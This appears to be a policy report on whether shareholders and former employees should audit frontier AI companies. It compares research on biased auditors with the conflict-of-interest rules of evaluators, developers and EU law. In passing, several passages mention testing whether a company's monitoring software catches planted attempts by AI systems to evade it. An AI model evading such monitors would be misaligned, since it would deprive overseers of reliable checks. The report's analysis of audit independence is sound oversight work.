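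The first experiment varied who employed the auditors and did not involve shares. A second experiment varied financial incentives. The researchers put 112 volunteers into groups of four, in which a buyer and a seller, each with an adviser, negotiated the price of a company. Each adviser then privately estimated the company's true value and earned a bonus for coming close to $14 million, the value set by a panel of experts. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

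Some advisers received a flat $9, some shared in their client's result, and some hoped for more work from the client. How they were paid made no significant difference to their private estimates, and even those on a flat fee took their client's side. It seems that simply belonging to a side can bias people, so a former employee might still not be neutral after selling her shares. But the experiment is very weak evidence about how money would affect someone with $3 million at stake. The advisers stood to gain only a few dollars, and with 56 of them spread over six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

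In a third experiment, advisers showed the same kind of bias even though they all received a flat fee. When Moore and colleagues offered these advisers a bet, 57% wagered that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% of all the estimates were that close. An auditor's confidence that her shares don't affect her is therefore weak evidence that they don't.

### Accountants and analysts who own shares

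Accountants may not own shares in the companies they audit, so researchers can rarely observe what happens when they do. *Auditor Stock Ownership, Investment Returns, and Audit Quality* (Eugster, Kallunki and colleagues, 2025) instead studied the private portfolios of Swedish auditors. Over half of those at the Big Four held shares in listed Swedish companies. Auditors who held shares tended to issue less cautious audit reports, and their clients more often narrowly avoided reporting a loss, which can be a sign of manipulated accounts.

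A 2024 draft of the study covers 4,155 auditors and about 140,000 sets of annual accounts from 1999 to 2015. One of its estimates implies that an auditor with a typical portfolio, worth about $8,000, had roughly 10% lower odds of flagging a problem in her report than an auditor with no shares. That estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers found no significant effect outside the Big Four audit firms.

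These auditors did not own shares in their clients, so a wish to protect the share price can't explain the pattern. Eugster and colleagues think the shareholders were more willing to take risks with their savings and their audits. If so, the study is better evidence about what kind of people buy shares than about how owning them affects an auditor.

Stock analysts are a closer comparison, because some own shares they recommend. *Analysts' stock ownership and stock recommendations* (Chan, Lin and colleagues, 2018) found that analysts who owned shares in a company put more effort into covering it and made more informative recommendations, but also predicted higher share prices than other analysts did. According to a summary by freewritings.law (2018), the study used reports from 74 firms between 2003 and 2012 and found that the owners' price predictions were less accurate than other analysts',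 but their earnings forecasts were neither less accurate nor more optimistic.

One plausible explanation is that a company's published earnings soon expose a bad forecast, whereas a price target depends more on opinion. Many findings in an AI audit are more like price targets. Chan and colleagues also found that 56% of the share-owning analysts got rid of their shares while still advising other people to buy, which is hard to explain by unconscious optimism.

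*Does Analyst Stock Ownership Affect Reporting Behavior?* (Johnston, 2013) reaches a contrary result, using two samples of analysts who owned shares, one from regulatory filings and one from voluntary disclosures. In a related paper, *Analyst stock ownership and reporting behavior*, the owners did seem optimistic, but they reported no differently while they owned the shares than when they didn't. Apparently, analysts who were already optimistic had chosen to own the stock. Former AI company staff may likewise have kept their shares because they trust the company, and they would probably still trust it after selling.

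Shares can influence an analyst who doesn't own them. *Affiliated Mutual Funds and Analyst Optimism* (Mola and Guidolin, 2007) examined recommendations from 1995 to 2003 and found that analysts tended to rate a stock favourably after investment funds linked to their employer had bought it.

### Drug advisers with financial ties

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether it should approve certain drugs. Some of them own shares in the drug's maker or a competitor, and others have consulted for such a company or received research money from one.

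*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined transcripts of 221 FDA drug advisory committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004, 76 of which had votes that could be analysed. Members with a tie to the drug's maker were 26% less likely to vote for the drug than members without one. But only 11 meetings could be used for this comparison, and the result is compatible with anything from a 61% reduction to a 39% increase. Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to vote for the drug, a statistically significant result, even though someone who owns shares in a competitor would have a financial reason to vote against it.

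The researchers suggest that experts with any tie to the industry may be friendlier towards it. The FDA may also have screened out people with stronger ties to the drug's maker. Without the members who had any tie, the vote would have been less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but no drug would have gained or lost a majority. That is reassuring about committees, where a dozen or so people might vote, but less so about an audit led by one person.

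*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. Members whose only financial ties were to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting for the drug, compared with members who had no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for a drug, a member with ties only to its maker would have about a 60% chance. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from those with none.

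Her results for shares are the closest available evidence on how owning shares might affect an auditor. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), published in The Milbank Quarterly, found that committee members who owned shares in a drug's maker, and in no competitor, voted for the drug more often. She later told a conference that owning a stake in the maker or sitting on its advisory board raised the chance of a favourable vote from 50% to 85%, the medical journal AJMC reported. Her published figure for advisory boards alone implies almost exactly the same increase, so the effect of shares by themselves may well be smaller. Companies may also invite experts onto their advisory boards because those experts already like their drugs, in which case the seat did not cause the vote.

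Other studies of FDA advisory committees reached different results. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. *Experts and Financial Ties*, by Kyle and Camara, found that members with industry ties voted for drugs more often and were also more skilled, and estimated that removing the ties would change their votes only slightly. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, reviewed 18 studies and judged the evidence on members' votes to be mixed. The evidence was much clearer for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of speaking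 in a drug's favour, perhaps because companies help to bring friendly speakers.

### The case that shares matter little

A good auditor has much more to lose than $30,000. If she hides a serious flaw and it later causes harm, she may never work in the field again, and her employer may lose every client that wants a credible report. Her colleagues can also challenge a lenient interpretation before it goes into the report. Many people audit AI companies because they fear what AI could do, and they would consider missing a danger far worse than a fall in the share price. One former OpenAI researcher, for example, put most of his family's wealth at risk rather than promise not to criticise the company.

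There is some evidence that concern for reputation improves audits. *Engagement Partner Attributes and Audit Quality* associates better audits with partners who own a larger part of their own accounting firm and so have more to lose if it is disgraced. But in *The consequences of reputation-damaging events for Big Four auditors*, Ege, Wang and Xu (2025) examined 110 such events and found no systematic sign that investors reacted badly to them. Moore and colleagues object more generally that the reasons to please a client are immediate and obvious, whereas a lawsuit or scandal is distant and may never come, so the two are very unlikely to balance exactly.

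Team review is probably the best of these protections, at least against biased interpretation. It is weaker against biased scope, because reviewers mostly check the work the team has done, and it fails if the company lets only one or two people see the evidence.

Concern about AI risk can strongly motivate an auditor, but it can also bias her. If she expects disaster, she may mistake a glitch in an unclear log for a warning sign. Her shares might bias her in the opposite direction, but nobody should count on the two biases cancelling out.

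Another argument for using shareholders as auditors, despite their bias, is that they know more. The analysts who owned shares worked harder, and the drug advisers with industry ties were more skilled. Cooper and Golec report that after Congress in effect barred advisers with conflicts, the average expertise on the committees fell sharply and their members voted for approval more often. This is a serious reason not to exclude people carelessly, but an expert who sells her shares keeps her knowledge. If she can sell, the only reason to let her keep them is the extra effort that owners may put in.

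No published study appears to have tested whether owning shares changes the judgement of AI auditors. Researchers could give evaluators identical invented evidence about a company in which some of them own shares, and compare their verdicts. They could also ask people to judge the same kind of evidence before and after they sell their shares, which would help separate the effect of owning shares from the optimism of those who keep them. Finding enough participants would be hard, because Moore and colleagues needed about 130 accountants to detect a gap of eight percentage points, and fewer people than that may be able to lead an audit of a frontier AI company.

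## What has been proposed for lead and supporting auditors?

The main proposal for letting shareholders help with audits comes from Brundage and colleagues, in the same January 2026 paper that defines frontier AI auditing. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let supporting auditors keep theirs if they disclose them. This compromise puts someone without shares in charge and lets people like the engineer do work that few others can. Stricter proposals would exclude everyone who owns shares in a company from its audit.

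### The rule for lead auditors

A lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the company. The engineer could lead an audit of her old employer only after disposing of all her shares and options. There is no exemption for small holdings, so evaluators don't have to value options or the shares of a private company, though this may seem harsh on someone with $500 of shares. Audits also lose little talent to this rule, because each needs only one lead.

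Lead auditors should also disclose "any indirect conflicts", but they don't have to sell indirect equity, such as an index fund. This is reasonable for an ordinary pension, since the amounts are small and the big technology companies are hard to avoid. But whether equity counts as direct depends on its legal form, not on the amount invested. An auditor with $1 million in a specialised fund that holds 30% of its assets in one AI company has $300,000 invested in that company. She could lead the audit after disclosing this, while a colleague who directly owned $500 of the company's shares could not. Brundage and colleagues suggest adapting existing guidance on auditors' investments, but they don't propose a limit.

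It is also unclear who counts as the lead. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the lead might sign the findings, so they seem to mean a person, but when a large professional firm hires specialist firms, the lead could be an organisation. If METR led an audit, the ban might cover only METR's own investments, or those of the director who signs, or those of all six people on its team. The ban should cover anyone who helps decide the scope or conclusions, because a personal interest can do the most damage in those decisions.

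Some audits may have no overall lead. Anthropic is working with METR, Accenture and SecureBio. If each reports separately, there may be nobody outside the company responsible for the whole audit.

### The rule for everyone else

Supporting auditors should disclose any equity they hold. Brundage and colleagues justify this lighter duty by the shortage of experts.

However, the paper's main text is stricter than the footnote that explains it. The main text says individual auditors should have "no direct financial stake in the companies they assess". The footnote says the ban applies to lead auditors "in particular", and everyone else need only disclose their stakes. A few paragraphs later, the main text also mentions only leads. The paper's ideal is probably a team without any shareholders, and the footnote is probably a concession to the shortage.

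The difference matters because Brundage and colleagues also want evaluators to justify and prominently disclose any departure from best practice. If no auditor should own shares, the evaluator must explain, for each specialist who does, why it could not find someone else. If the ban covers only leads, the evaluator could give every supporting role to a shareholder without explaining why, as long as each disclosed their shares. The stricter reading better fits the argument that experts are scarce, since scarcity is a reason to use a shareholder only where nobody else is qualified.

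Few people have committed to either reading. The paper has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, but states that only Brundage, as corresponding author, necessarily endorses all of it.

### Former employees

Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. They don't say how long these should last. If a long period would exclude too many people, they suggest that recent employees work as subcontractors with "a very specific technical remit" rather than as lead auditors. An engineer, for example, might test whether her old employer's monitoring software catches planted attempts to evade it, and hand over the results. Someone else would decide whether the audit covers monitoring and how the report describes any failures.

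Cooling-off periods apply to people who recently worked for the company, whether or not they own shares. A researcher who left last month with no shares would need one. Someone who left six years ago and kept her shares probably would not, but she would still have to disclose them. The engineer left recently and owns shares, so both rules apply to her.

A narrow role may lead the engineer to examine her own work, a drawback that Brundage and colleagues don't discuss. The company hired her to build its monitoring software, so testing that software is the task that best uses her knowledge. She might be reluctant to find fault with it even if she had sold all her shares. The evaluator could avoid this by asking her to explain the software and suggest ways to defeat it, while a colleague runs the tests and grades the results.

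Under the same proposal, people without professional accreditation could also take restricted roles, such as technical analysis, to gain experience. This is a good way to train auditors, but a team might then consist of a former employee who knows the company well and several newcomers who cannot tell when she is wrong. The lead would therefore need enough technical knowledge to challenge her.

### Who would see the disclosures?

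Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of conflicts of interest, which could list each auditor's affiliations and financial stakes. A reader who doubted a lenient finding could look up who had worked on it. A former colleague who knew of a holding could notice that it was missing from the register.

Such a register would have to name individual auditors, whereas companies currently sometimes don't even reveal which organisation evaluated them. It would also make auditors' private wealth public, which might deter some good candidates. Publishing broad ranges, such as "$1 million to $5 million", would be less intrusive and still give readers most of the information they need.

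Brundage and colleagues don't say whether a supporting auditor's disclosure must appear in the register or telling the evaluator is enough. Their list of what an audit report should contain covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning, recommendations and documentation, but not the team's financial interests. Adding a line about those interests to the report would take little effort, and more people would see it.

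No outside body yet judges an evaluator's reasons for making an exception, so the evaluator decides whether they are good enough. Publishing them at least lets readers disagree. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The new body could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

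### Could the lead auditor be a front?

An evaluator could get around the rule by naming a lead auditor who owns no shares and letting a subcontractor who does own some do the real work. Brundage and colleagues don't consider this a decisive objection, because it could happen under any conflict-of-interest rules. They see it as another reason to require lead auditors to sign their findings, which they say has improved results in financial auditing.

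Their reply is only partly convincing. People do lend their names to work they haven't done, with or without rules about shares, but the ban gives evaluators a new reason to arrange it. An evaluator that wanted the engineer in charge might name a colleague as the lead and call the engineer a technical adviser, which would mislead readers about whose judgement they were relying on. Without the ban, the evaluator would name the engineer as the lead.

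Even so, the ban is worth having. The engineer would have to disclose her shares in either role, so the evaluator could not hide them without breaking another rule. Most evaluators probably want to comply, and those would actually put someone else in charge.

Accidental fronts are a bigger worry. The lead might be an expert in corporate governance who cannot interpret the monitoring logs, and the company might let only two members of the team, including an engineer who owns shares, read its most sensitive files. If the engineer concludes that missing 6 of 100 planted attempts is a minor gap, the lead has little basis for disagreeing, and her view goes into the report. A shareholder has then decided the most important finding, even though nobody planned to evade the rule.

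The engineer also has more to gain from leniency if the lead merely repeats her verdict. In the earlier invented example, a lead could expect to gain ten times as much from leniency as a specialist with the same shares. If the lead repeats the engineer's verdict, the engineer's expected gain is much closer to a lead's.

Signing the report makes the lead answerable for it but doesn't help him to read the logs. A record of who chose each test, who interpreted the results and who drafted the conclusions would be more useful. Brundage and colleagues already want auditors to document their methods, evidence and reasoning well enough for another auditor to verify the results. Adding names to that record would take almost no extra work and would help an overseer notice when the lead is only a front. The evaluator could also insist that someone without shares sees everything the shareholder sees.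 If the company will let only one person see a file, that person should not be a shareholder.

### When must a supporting auditor step aside?

The most serious gap in the proposal is that no shareholding, however large, automatically keeps a supporting auditor off an audit. The engineer could do the same work whether she disclosed $500 or $50 million of shares. She could also keep shares she was free to sell, because Brundage and colleagues don't ask supporting auditors to divest.

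An evaluator that adopted the proposal would therefore have to set its own limits. It might allow people with small holdings to serve in any supporting role, and let those with larger holdings describe the company's systems but not grade them. It would have reason to exclude anyone whose wealth is mostly in the company's shares. It would also need to limit how many shareholders may serve together, since five on a team of six could outvote the lead or keep arguing until the lead gave in.

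The proposal also covers only equity that auditors hold now. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines a brother and sister who found an AI company. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves, and sets up an organisation that evaluates the company. During the evaluation, she offers him a job with as much equity as he gave up, and he writes a favourable report. Bak-Coleman uses the story to criticise AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's December 2025 standard for independent evaluations, but the brother would also pass the ownership test that Brundage and colleagues set for lead auditors, because he owns no shares during the evaluation. An evaluator could close this gap by asking people about shares they have recently given away or expect to receive.

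Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that edge cases need more detailed standards. Brundage describes the paper as "only a vision" in *The Launch of AVERI*, a post announcing his institute. He calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more ambitious "gold standard" that is specific enough for auditors to follow. AVERI does not appear to have published one yet. Its donors include current and former employees of frontier AI companies, some of whom may own the kind of shares such a standard would restrict. Brundage writes that none of the donors are executives at those companies and that no single donor provides most of its funding. Even so, AVERI would do well to let people without such ties draft the rules on shares.

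### Stricter proposals

Anthropic's October statement against evaluators holding equity made no exception for supporting auditors. A month later, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) proposed recusing anyone who holds direct equity in the evaluated company, or whose immediate family member does. Their paper, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, is about licensed outside bodies that would check whether AI systems meet set requirements. They credit the recusal rule to the drafters of AEF-1, so the stricter approach is slightly older than the one in Brundage and colleagues' paper. Some of AVERI's staff also helped write AEF-1.

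Kalkar and colleagues agree that qualified evaluators are few and that many come from the companies' own staff. But they propose training and certifying more people, and testing evaluators' skills independently. Some tests could be hidden among an evaluator's ordinary work so that she doesn't know which cases are real. They would also let evaluators hire specialist subcontractors, as long as one lead organisation remains accountable. However, their recusal rule, as written, also applies to subcontractors, so the engineer could not join the team that way.

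Their approach is simpler to apply and harder to evade, since shareholders who can't work on the audit in any role gain nothing by using someone else as a front. Its weakness is that training the people it needs will take years. Kalkar and colleagues concede that no institutions yet exist to certify AI evaluators, but six companies want to hire auditors this month.

The choice between the two approaches depends largely on whether people can sell their shares. Former Meta employees usually can, while former OpenAI employees often can't. A reasonable way to combine the approaches would be to recuse every shareholder by default and make an exception only for a supporting auditor who can't sell and whose knowledge nobody else has. The evaluator would publish its reasons for each exception. On the stricter reading, the main text of Brundage and colleagues' paper would require something close to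 this.

### A team of five

Suppose an evaluator chooses five people to audit Anthropic in January 2027, when most former employees still can't sell most of their shares. The table applies both sets of rules to them, using the more lenient reading of Brundage and colleagues.

| Team member | Brundage and colleagues | Kalkar and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead auditor with a pension in an index fund | May lead, but should disclose any indirect conflict | May serve |
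| Engineer who left Anthropic recently and has unsold shares | May not lead, but may take a narrow technical role if she discloses her shares | Must step aside |
| Security specialist who owns Meta shares | May serve, but it is unclear whether he must disclose them | May serve, since the rule covers only shares in the evaluated company |
| Analyst whose husband works at Anthropic | May serve, since the rule does not mention family | Must step aside if her husband owns Anthropic shares |
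| Tester with no ties | May serve | May serve |

Brundage and colleagues' rule would let all five take part. Kalkar and colleagues' rule would probably remove two, including the only person who knows which logs the monitoring software never saved. Her colleagues could still interview her about them.

The lead's index fund is the easiest case. She should mention it in one line, and nobody should object. If every team member had to list every company in their pension funds, readers would struggle to find the engineer's shares among hundreds of trivial entries.

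The security specialist's case is harder. Supporting auditors must disclose "any equity they hold", which, read literally, includes his Meta shares. But the phrase comes right after a ban on equity in the audited company, so he could honestly think it referred only to Anthropic. He could even lead the audit, because the ban on direct equity doesn't cover competitors. Some medical bodies are stricter. Bak-Coleman notes that two American heart associations let experts with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss a recommendation but not vote on it. The specialist should at least disclose his shares, and someone else should lead the audit.

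The analyst owns no shares in her own name, but her husband almost certainly has some. If they live in California, the law usually treats shares that he earned during the marriage as belonging to both of them, so she may hold direct equity without realising it. Even if they sold the shares, her husband would still depend on Anthropic for his salary, and she might have to assess his team's work. The evaluator should keep her off this audit. It could assign her to audit Meta instead, but then her family would own shares in a competitor of the audited company, as the security specialist does now.

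The tester has nothing to disclose, but he should still fill in the form. If the register left him out, readers could not tell whether he had no shares or nobody had asked him.

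## What do evaluators, AI companies and laws require now?

Evaluators' own rules are mostly stricter than the compromise that Brundage and colleagues proposed. Apollo Research and Transluce, which are both assessing OpenAI, bar anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, even in a supporting role. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. The law requires much less. European law requires some experts to be independent but doesn't limit the shares they can own, and the frontier AI laws that California and New York passed don't require outside audits.

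### AEF-1, the shared standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published AEF-1, a voluntary standard, on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded the forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In its September letter, the forum named METR, Transluce and the biological-risk nonprofit SecureBio as early adopters.

The standard addresses conflicts of interest in three sections. Section 2.2 forbids the company being evaluated from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and apply a conflict-of-interest policy. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts relevant to each evaluation, and a checklist breaks this duty into specific questions, such as whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

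According to Kalkar and colleagues, AEF-1 says that any individual who holds direct equity in the evaluated company should step aside. But each evaluator writes its own policy under section 2.3, so two evaluators could both follow AEF-1 and still treat the same shareholder differently, for example because they disagree about how large a holding has to be before it matters.

The standard is more lenient about competitors. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which is analysing OpenAI's models and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under section 2.4. Section 2.2 would not rule out the arrangement even if Anthropic controlled Goodfire, because Anthropic is not the company under evaluation. Neither Anthropic nor Goodfire has said publicly whether the investment gives Anthropic any control. Readers of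 Goodfire's work on OpenAI would want to know, since a competitor like Anthropic could gain from a harsh finding about OpenAI.

### Transluce's rule

Transluce has the most detailed policy, which it last revised on 3 November 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI announced its pilot. Under the *Independence and Transparency Policy*, staff who carry out or oversee an evaluation meant to provide public accountability must report potential conflicts. Transluce may then keep them off the evaluation or have others check their work more closely. It always recuses people who work for the developer or have a "significant financial interest" in it, including through a spouse, a "spousal equivalent" or a dependant.

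This test covers the engineer's unexercised options and any side agreement about someone else's shares, which a question about share ownership alone could miss.

The rule is hard to apply because Transluce gives no figure for "significant". Ten thousand Anthropic shares clearly qualify and five probably don't, but Transluce has to judge the cases in between. A $20,000 holding might be most of a young researcher's savings but a minor investment for her director. A published threshold would let applicants work out in advance whether they needed to sell, and would protect Transluce from the suspicion that it had relaxed the rule for someone it especially wanted to hire.

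Transluce's recusal rule probably doesn't apply to someone who only holds index funds, for example through an ordinary pension. Transluce's definition of direct equity excludes diversified funds, but the rule uses the phrase "significant financial interest" instead of the defined term, which looks like a drafting mistake.

Another gap could matter more. People who carry out or oversee an evaluation must report conflicts, but they are automatically recused only from "carrying out" evaluations. Read literally, this rule would let a research director who owned shares in Anthropic approve the scope of an Anthropic evaluation and edit its conclusions, as long as she ran none of the tests. Transluce could still recuse her under its general duty to mitigate conflicts, and probably would. But the automatic rule should also cover decisions about scope and conclusions, because that is where a shareholder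 can do the most harm.

The policy covers employees, board members and contractors whom Transluce's staff directly supervise. It might not cover a specialist firm that ran its own tests and sent in the results. Brundage and colleagues suggested subcontracting as a way to use recent employees of AI companies, so some subcontractors might well own shares in those companies.

Transluce also promises to publish information relevant to potential conflicts alongside its findings, including funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors and their employees. It doesn't specifically mention shares that team members own in a competitor. Transluce itself holds no equity in AI developers.

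### Apollo Research and METR

Apollo Research has the shortest rule. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that the company recuses anyone who "is considered to have a financial interest" in an organisation from evaluating it. The rule sets no minimum amount, so someone with five shares would have to sell them or work on something else. Apollo does not explain who decides whether someone has a financial interest. Taken literally, the rule would also bar anyone whose pension fund owned some Alphabet shares from evaluating Google. That would leave very few people, so Apollo presumably doesn't apply it that way.

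Apollo published these norms as a selection from a longer internal policy. The selection doesn't mention relatives or competitors. Brundage and colleagues left open whether a supporting auditor could keep her shares by disclosing them. Apollo's norms don't allow this, because they apply to "any individual".

METR's approach is more flexible. On its website, METR commits to mitigating conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing any unmitigated ones in its reports on companies. That summary of its policy doesn't list particular kinds of holdings, relatives or competitors. METR can therefore respond to ties that a list of forbidden investments would miss, such as an auditor's close friendship with the head of the team under review. But an engineer with shares can't tell from the summary whether METR would let her join an audit.

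Readers may also learn less than they expect from METR's promise to disclose unmitigated conflicts. Suppose METR let the engineer explain Anthropic's monitoring software to the team but not grade it, and concluded that this had dealt with the conflict. It could then leave her shares out of the report without breaking its promise. Some readers would disagree that limiting her role was enough, but they could object only if they knew about the shares. It would be better for METR to disclose any holding that required mitigation and what METR did about it.

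Goodfire, Accenture and AVERI do not appear to have published rules on shares that individual evaluators own. This is particularly relevant for Accenture, a large consulting firm whose staff could easily own shares in any listed AI company. SecureBio has adopted AEF-1, so it should have its own policy under section 2.3.

### What the AI companies ask for

Anthropic seems to be the only big developer that has taken a public position on evaluators holding equity. In October it opposed the practice and made no exception for small amounts. It also wrote that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally.

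But Anthropic may not have been writing about individuals, since the same announcement describes three organisations, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, as evaluators. On the narrowest reading, the statement would bar METR from owning Anthropic shares but would let its employees own them. That would make it almost pointless for METR, a charity whose staff are much more likely than the organisation itself to own such shares. Anthropic could easily clarify what it meant, but the broader reading, which bars everyone on the team from owning shares, fits its stated aim of independence much better.

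If the broader reading is right, a METR employee working inside Anthropic must meet a stricter test than the one in METR's own summary. METR might let her disclose a small holding and keep working, while Anthropic would expect her to have none. Anthropic is unusually well placed to check, because it has records of the options and shares it has awarded to its staff. But it is somewhat awkward for a company to vet its own auditors' finances, so METR would be wise to do the checking itself and ask Anthropic only to confirm particular facts.

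OpenAI does not appear to have published an equivalent rule, though its agreements with evaluators may contain one. Apollo and Transluce would apply their own rules either way.

The table lists the published rules. "Not stated" means the published wording doesn't settle the point, although an evaluator may deal with it internally.

| | Who is covered | Which holding triggers action | Family holdings | Result | Shares in competitors |
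| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AEF-1 | Staff on the evaluation | Direct equity | Spouse, equivalent or dependant | Disclosure, and recusal according to Kalkar and colleagues | Evaluator must disclose a competitor's stake in it |
| Transluce | Employees, board members, supervised contractors | "Significant" financial interest | Spouse, equivalent or dependant | Recusal, plus disclosure with the findings | No automatic recusal |
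| Apollo Research | Any individual | Any financial interest | Not stated | Recusal | Not stated |
| METR | People working on its company assessments | Decided case by case | Not stated | Mitigation, then disclosure of what remains | Not stated |
| Anthropic | "Evaluators", perhaps only organisations | Any equity | Not stated | Should not hold it | Not stated |

None of these published rules distinguishes between lead and supporting auditors, so they have no clear equivalent to the central compromise in Brundage and colleagues' paper, under which a shareholder may help with an audit but not lead it. METR could still reach the same result in a particular case.

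### The team of five under these rules

Transluce and Apollo have the clearest rules, so theirs are the best to apply to the five people from the previous section, who want to audit Anthropic in January 2027.

Both rules require the engineer with unsold Anthropic shares to step aside, even though the lock-up prevents her from selling them. Neither rule has an exception for scarce expertise, so it doesn't matter that only she knows which logs the monitoring software didn't keep.

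Whether the analyst whose husband works at Anthropic would have to step aside depends on the evaluator. Transluce would count his shares as hers and recuse her if they were significant, as they almost certainly would be after he had spent a few years at the company. Apollo's published rule doesn't mention spouses, but it would also exclude her if California law makes her a part-owner of his shares. A couple in London with the same wealth and the same reasons to hope for a good result might be treated differently, which is hard to defend. Apollo could fix this by adding a few words about family.

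The security specialist who owns Meta shares may join an evaluation of another company under either rule, because both rules concern interests in the organisation being evaluated. At Transluce, he would probably have to report the shares as a potential conflict, and his manager could then ask someone else to check his work. If Transluce audited Meta a month later and his holding was significant, he would have to step aside.

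The lead auditor with the index fund and the tester with no investments may both serve, if Apollo ignores ordinary funds. So Transluce would probably lose two of the five, and Apollo one or two. That loss would matter to an evaluator with only five suitable people. A fixed threshold would be most useful then, because managers might otherwise be tempted to decide that the engineer's interest was not "significant".

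### Are there loopholes in AEF-1?

Joe Bak-Coleman published a criticism of AEF-1 on 3 December 2026. He had earlier posted about the forum's ties to the AI industry, and people involved in the project had responded by pointing him to the standard. He objects that the document is about 19 pages long and cites 39 sources, nearly all of them about AI, but makes no use of the large body of research on conflicts of interest. He notes that medical editors have a widely used policy that fits on about a page.

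His strongest point is that the checklist's employment question covers only staff who *simultaneously* work for the company or a direct competitor. The engineer could leave Anthropic on a Friday, join an evaluator on the Monday and truthfully answer no, as could a consultant whose contract ended last week. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

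Bak-Coleman gives examples from published evaluations. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR, which credits him with work on the evaluations and infrastructure for its *Frontier Risk Report*. That report covered OpenAI. Cunningham had written publicly about his move, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his recent job at OpenAI. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and contributed to the safety document that the company published with its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Neither case is evidence of a biased result.

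The criticism about families is right too, though the gap is smaller. AEF-1 covers direct equity held by a spouse, a spousal equivalent or a dependant, but it has no specific question about siblings, parents or adult children. It would not cover the brother in Bak-Coleman's hypothetical story, who gives his shares to his sister. Transluce's policy names the same three kinds of relative, so its automatic recusal rule would not apply to him either.

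How serious these gaps are depends on how an evaluator reads section 2.4, whose general wording requires it to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A job that ended last month is surely a potential conflict, and so is a sister's large holding of the company's shares. Bak-Coleman writes only that no *specific prompt* in the checklist would catch the conflicts in his story, and an evaluator that took the general duty seriously would disclose them anyway. His example of an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic comes from the disclosures in METR's November assessment, where the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No".

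Still, people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it. A checklist exists so that busy or reluctant evaluators don't have to work out for themselves what counts, but this one omits some of the most common ties in the field. The forum could add questions about jobs and consulting in the past few years, close relatives beyond the household, and shares that someone has recently given away. The field would lose very few auditors as a result, because the answers would lead to disclosure and not automatically to exclusion.

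The forum and its members do not appear to have replied to this second post yet.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act affects three groups of outsiders who might examine an AI company, and the rules are different for each.

Members of the scientific panel, a group of experts that advises the EU's AI Office, have the clearest legal duties. The AI Act requires them to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. Each must also draw up a public declaration of interests. A March 2025 regulation governs these declarations, which also cover the interests of close family members, according to Uuk (2026), *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. These rules are in force. The Act does not set a maximum shareholding, but an expert with a large stake in any AI company, including a competitor of the one under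 discussion, would struggle to claim independence from every provider.

The European Commission can also appoint experts to evaluate a particular model on its behalf. The Act requires them to meet the same independence criteria as panel members. Under a draft regulation published in March 2026, the Commission would judge whether an expert is independent of a provider by considering shared ownership, governance, management, personnel and resources, as well as contracts over the previous 12 months.

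This list seems to have been written with organisations in mind. Two firms with the same parent company clearly have shared ownership, but it is doubtful that an engineer shares ownership with Anthropic because she has some of its stock. Her unexercised options might count as a contract with the company, but it would be odd to cover those and not require her to sell ordinary shares. The draft would be clearer if it mentioned financial interests.

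Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, found other weaknesses in the draft. The Commission would only have to take the criteria into account, so it could still appoint an expert who failed one. The draft also did not require appointed experts to declare conflicts of interest, although members of the scientific panel must. Yet these experts could get deep access to a model, including its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. They could therefore see at least as much as METR's team did at Anthropic, while the rule about their interests would be looser than Transluce's or Apollo's.

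Under Uuk's remedy, appointed evaluators could have no current ties to any provider of general-purpose models, and the current interests of their close relatives would count too. But until 2 August 2028, people could come straight from an AI company without any restriction based on their old job, because so few candidates are qualified. After that date, a conflict involving any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude them. For the two years before those 12 months, the Commission would consider only ties to the company under evaluation, and these would not necessarily disqualify anyone.

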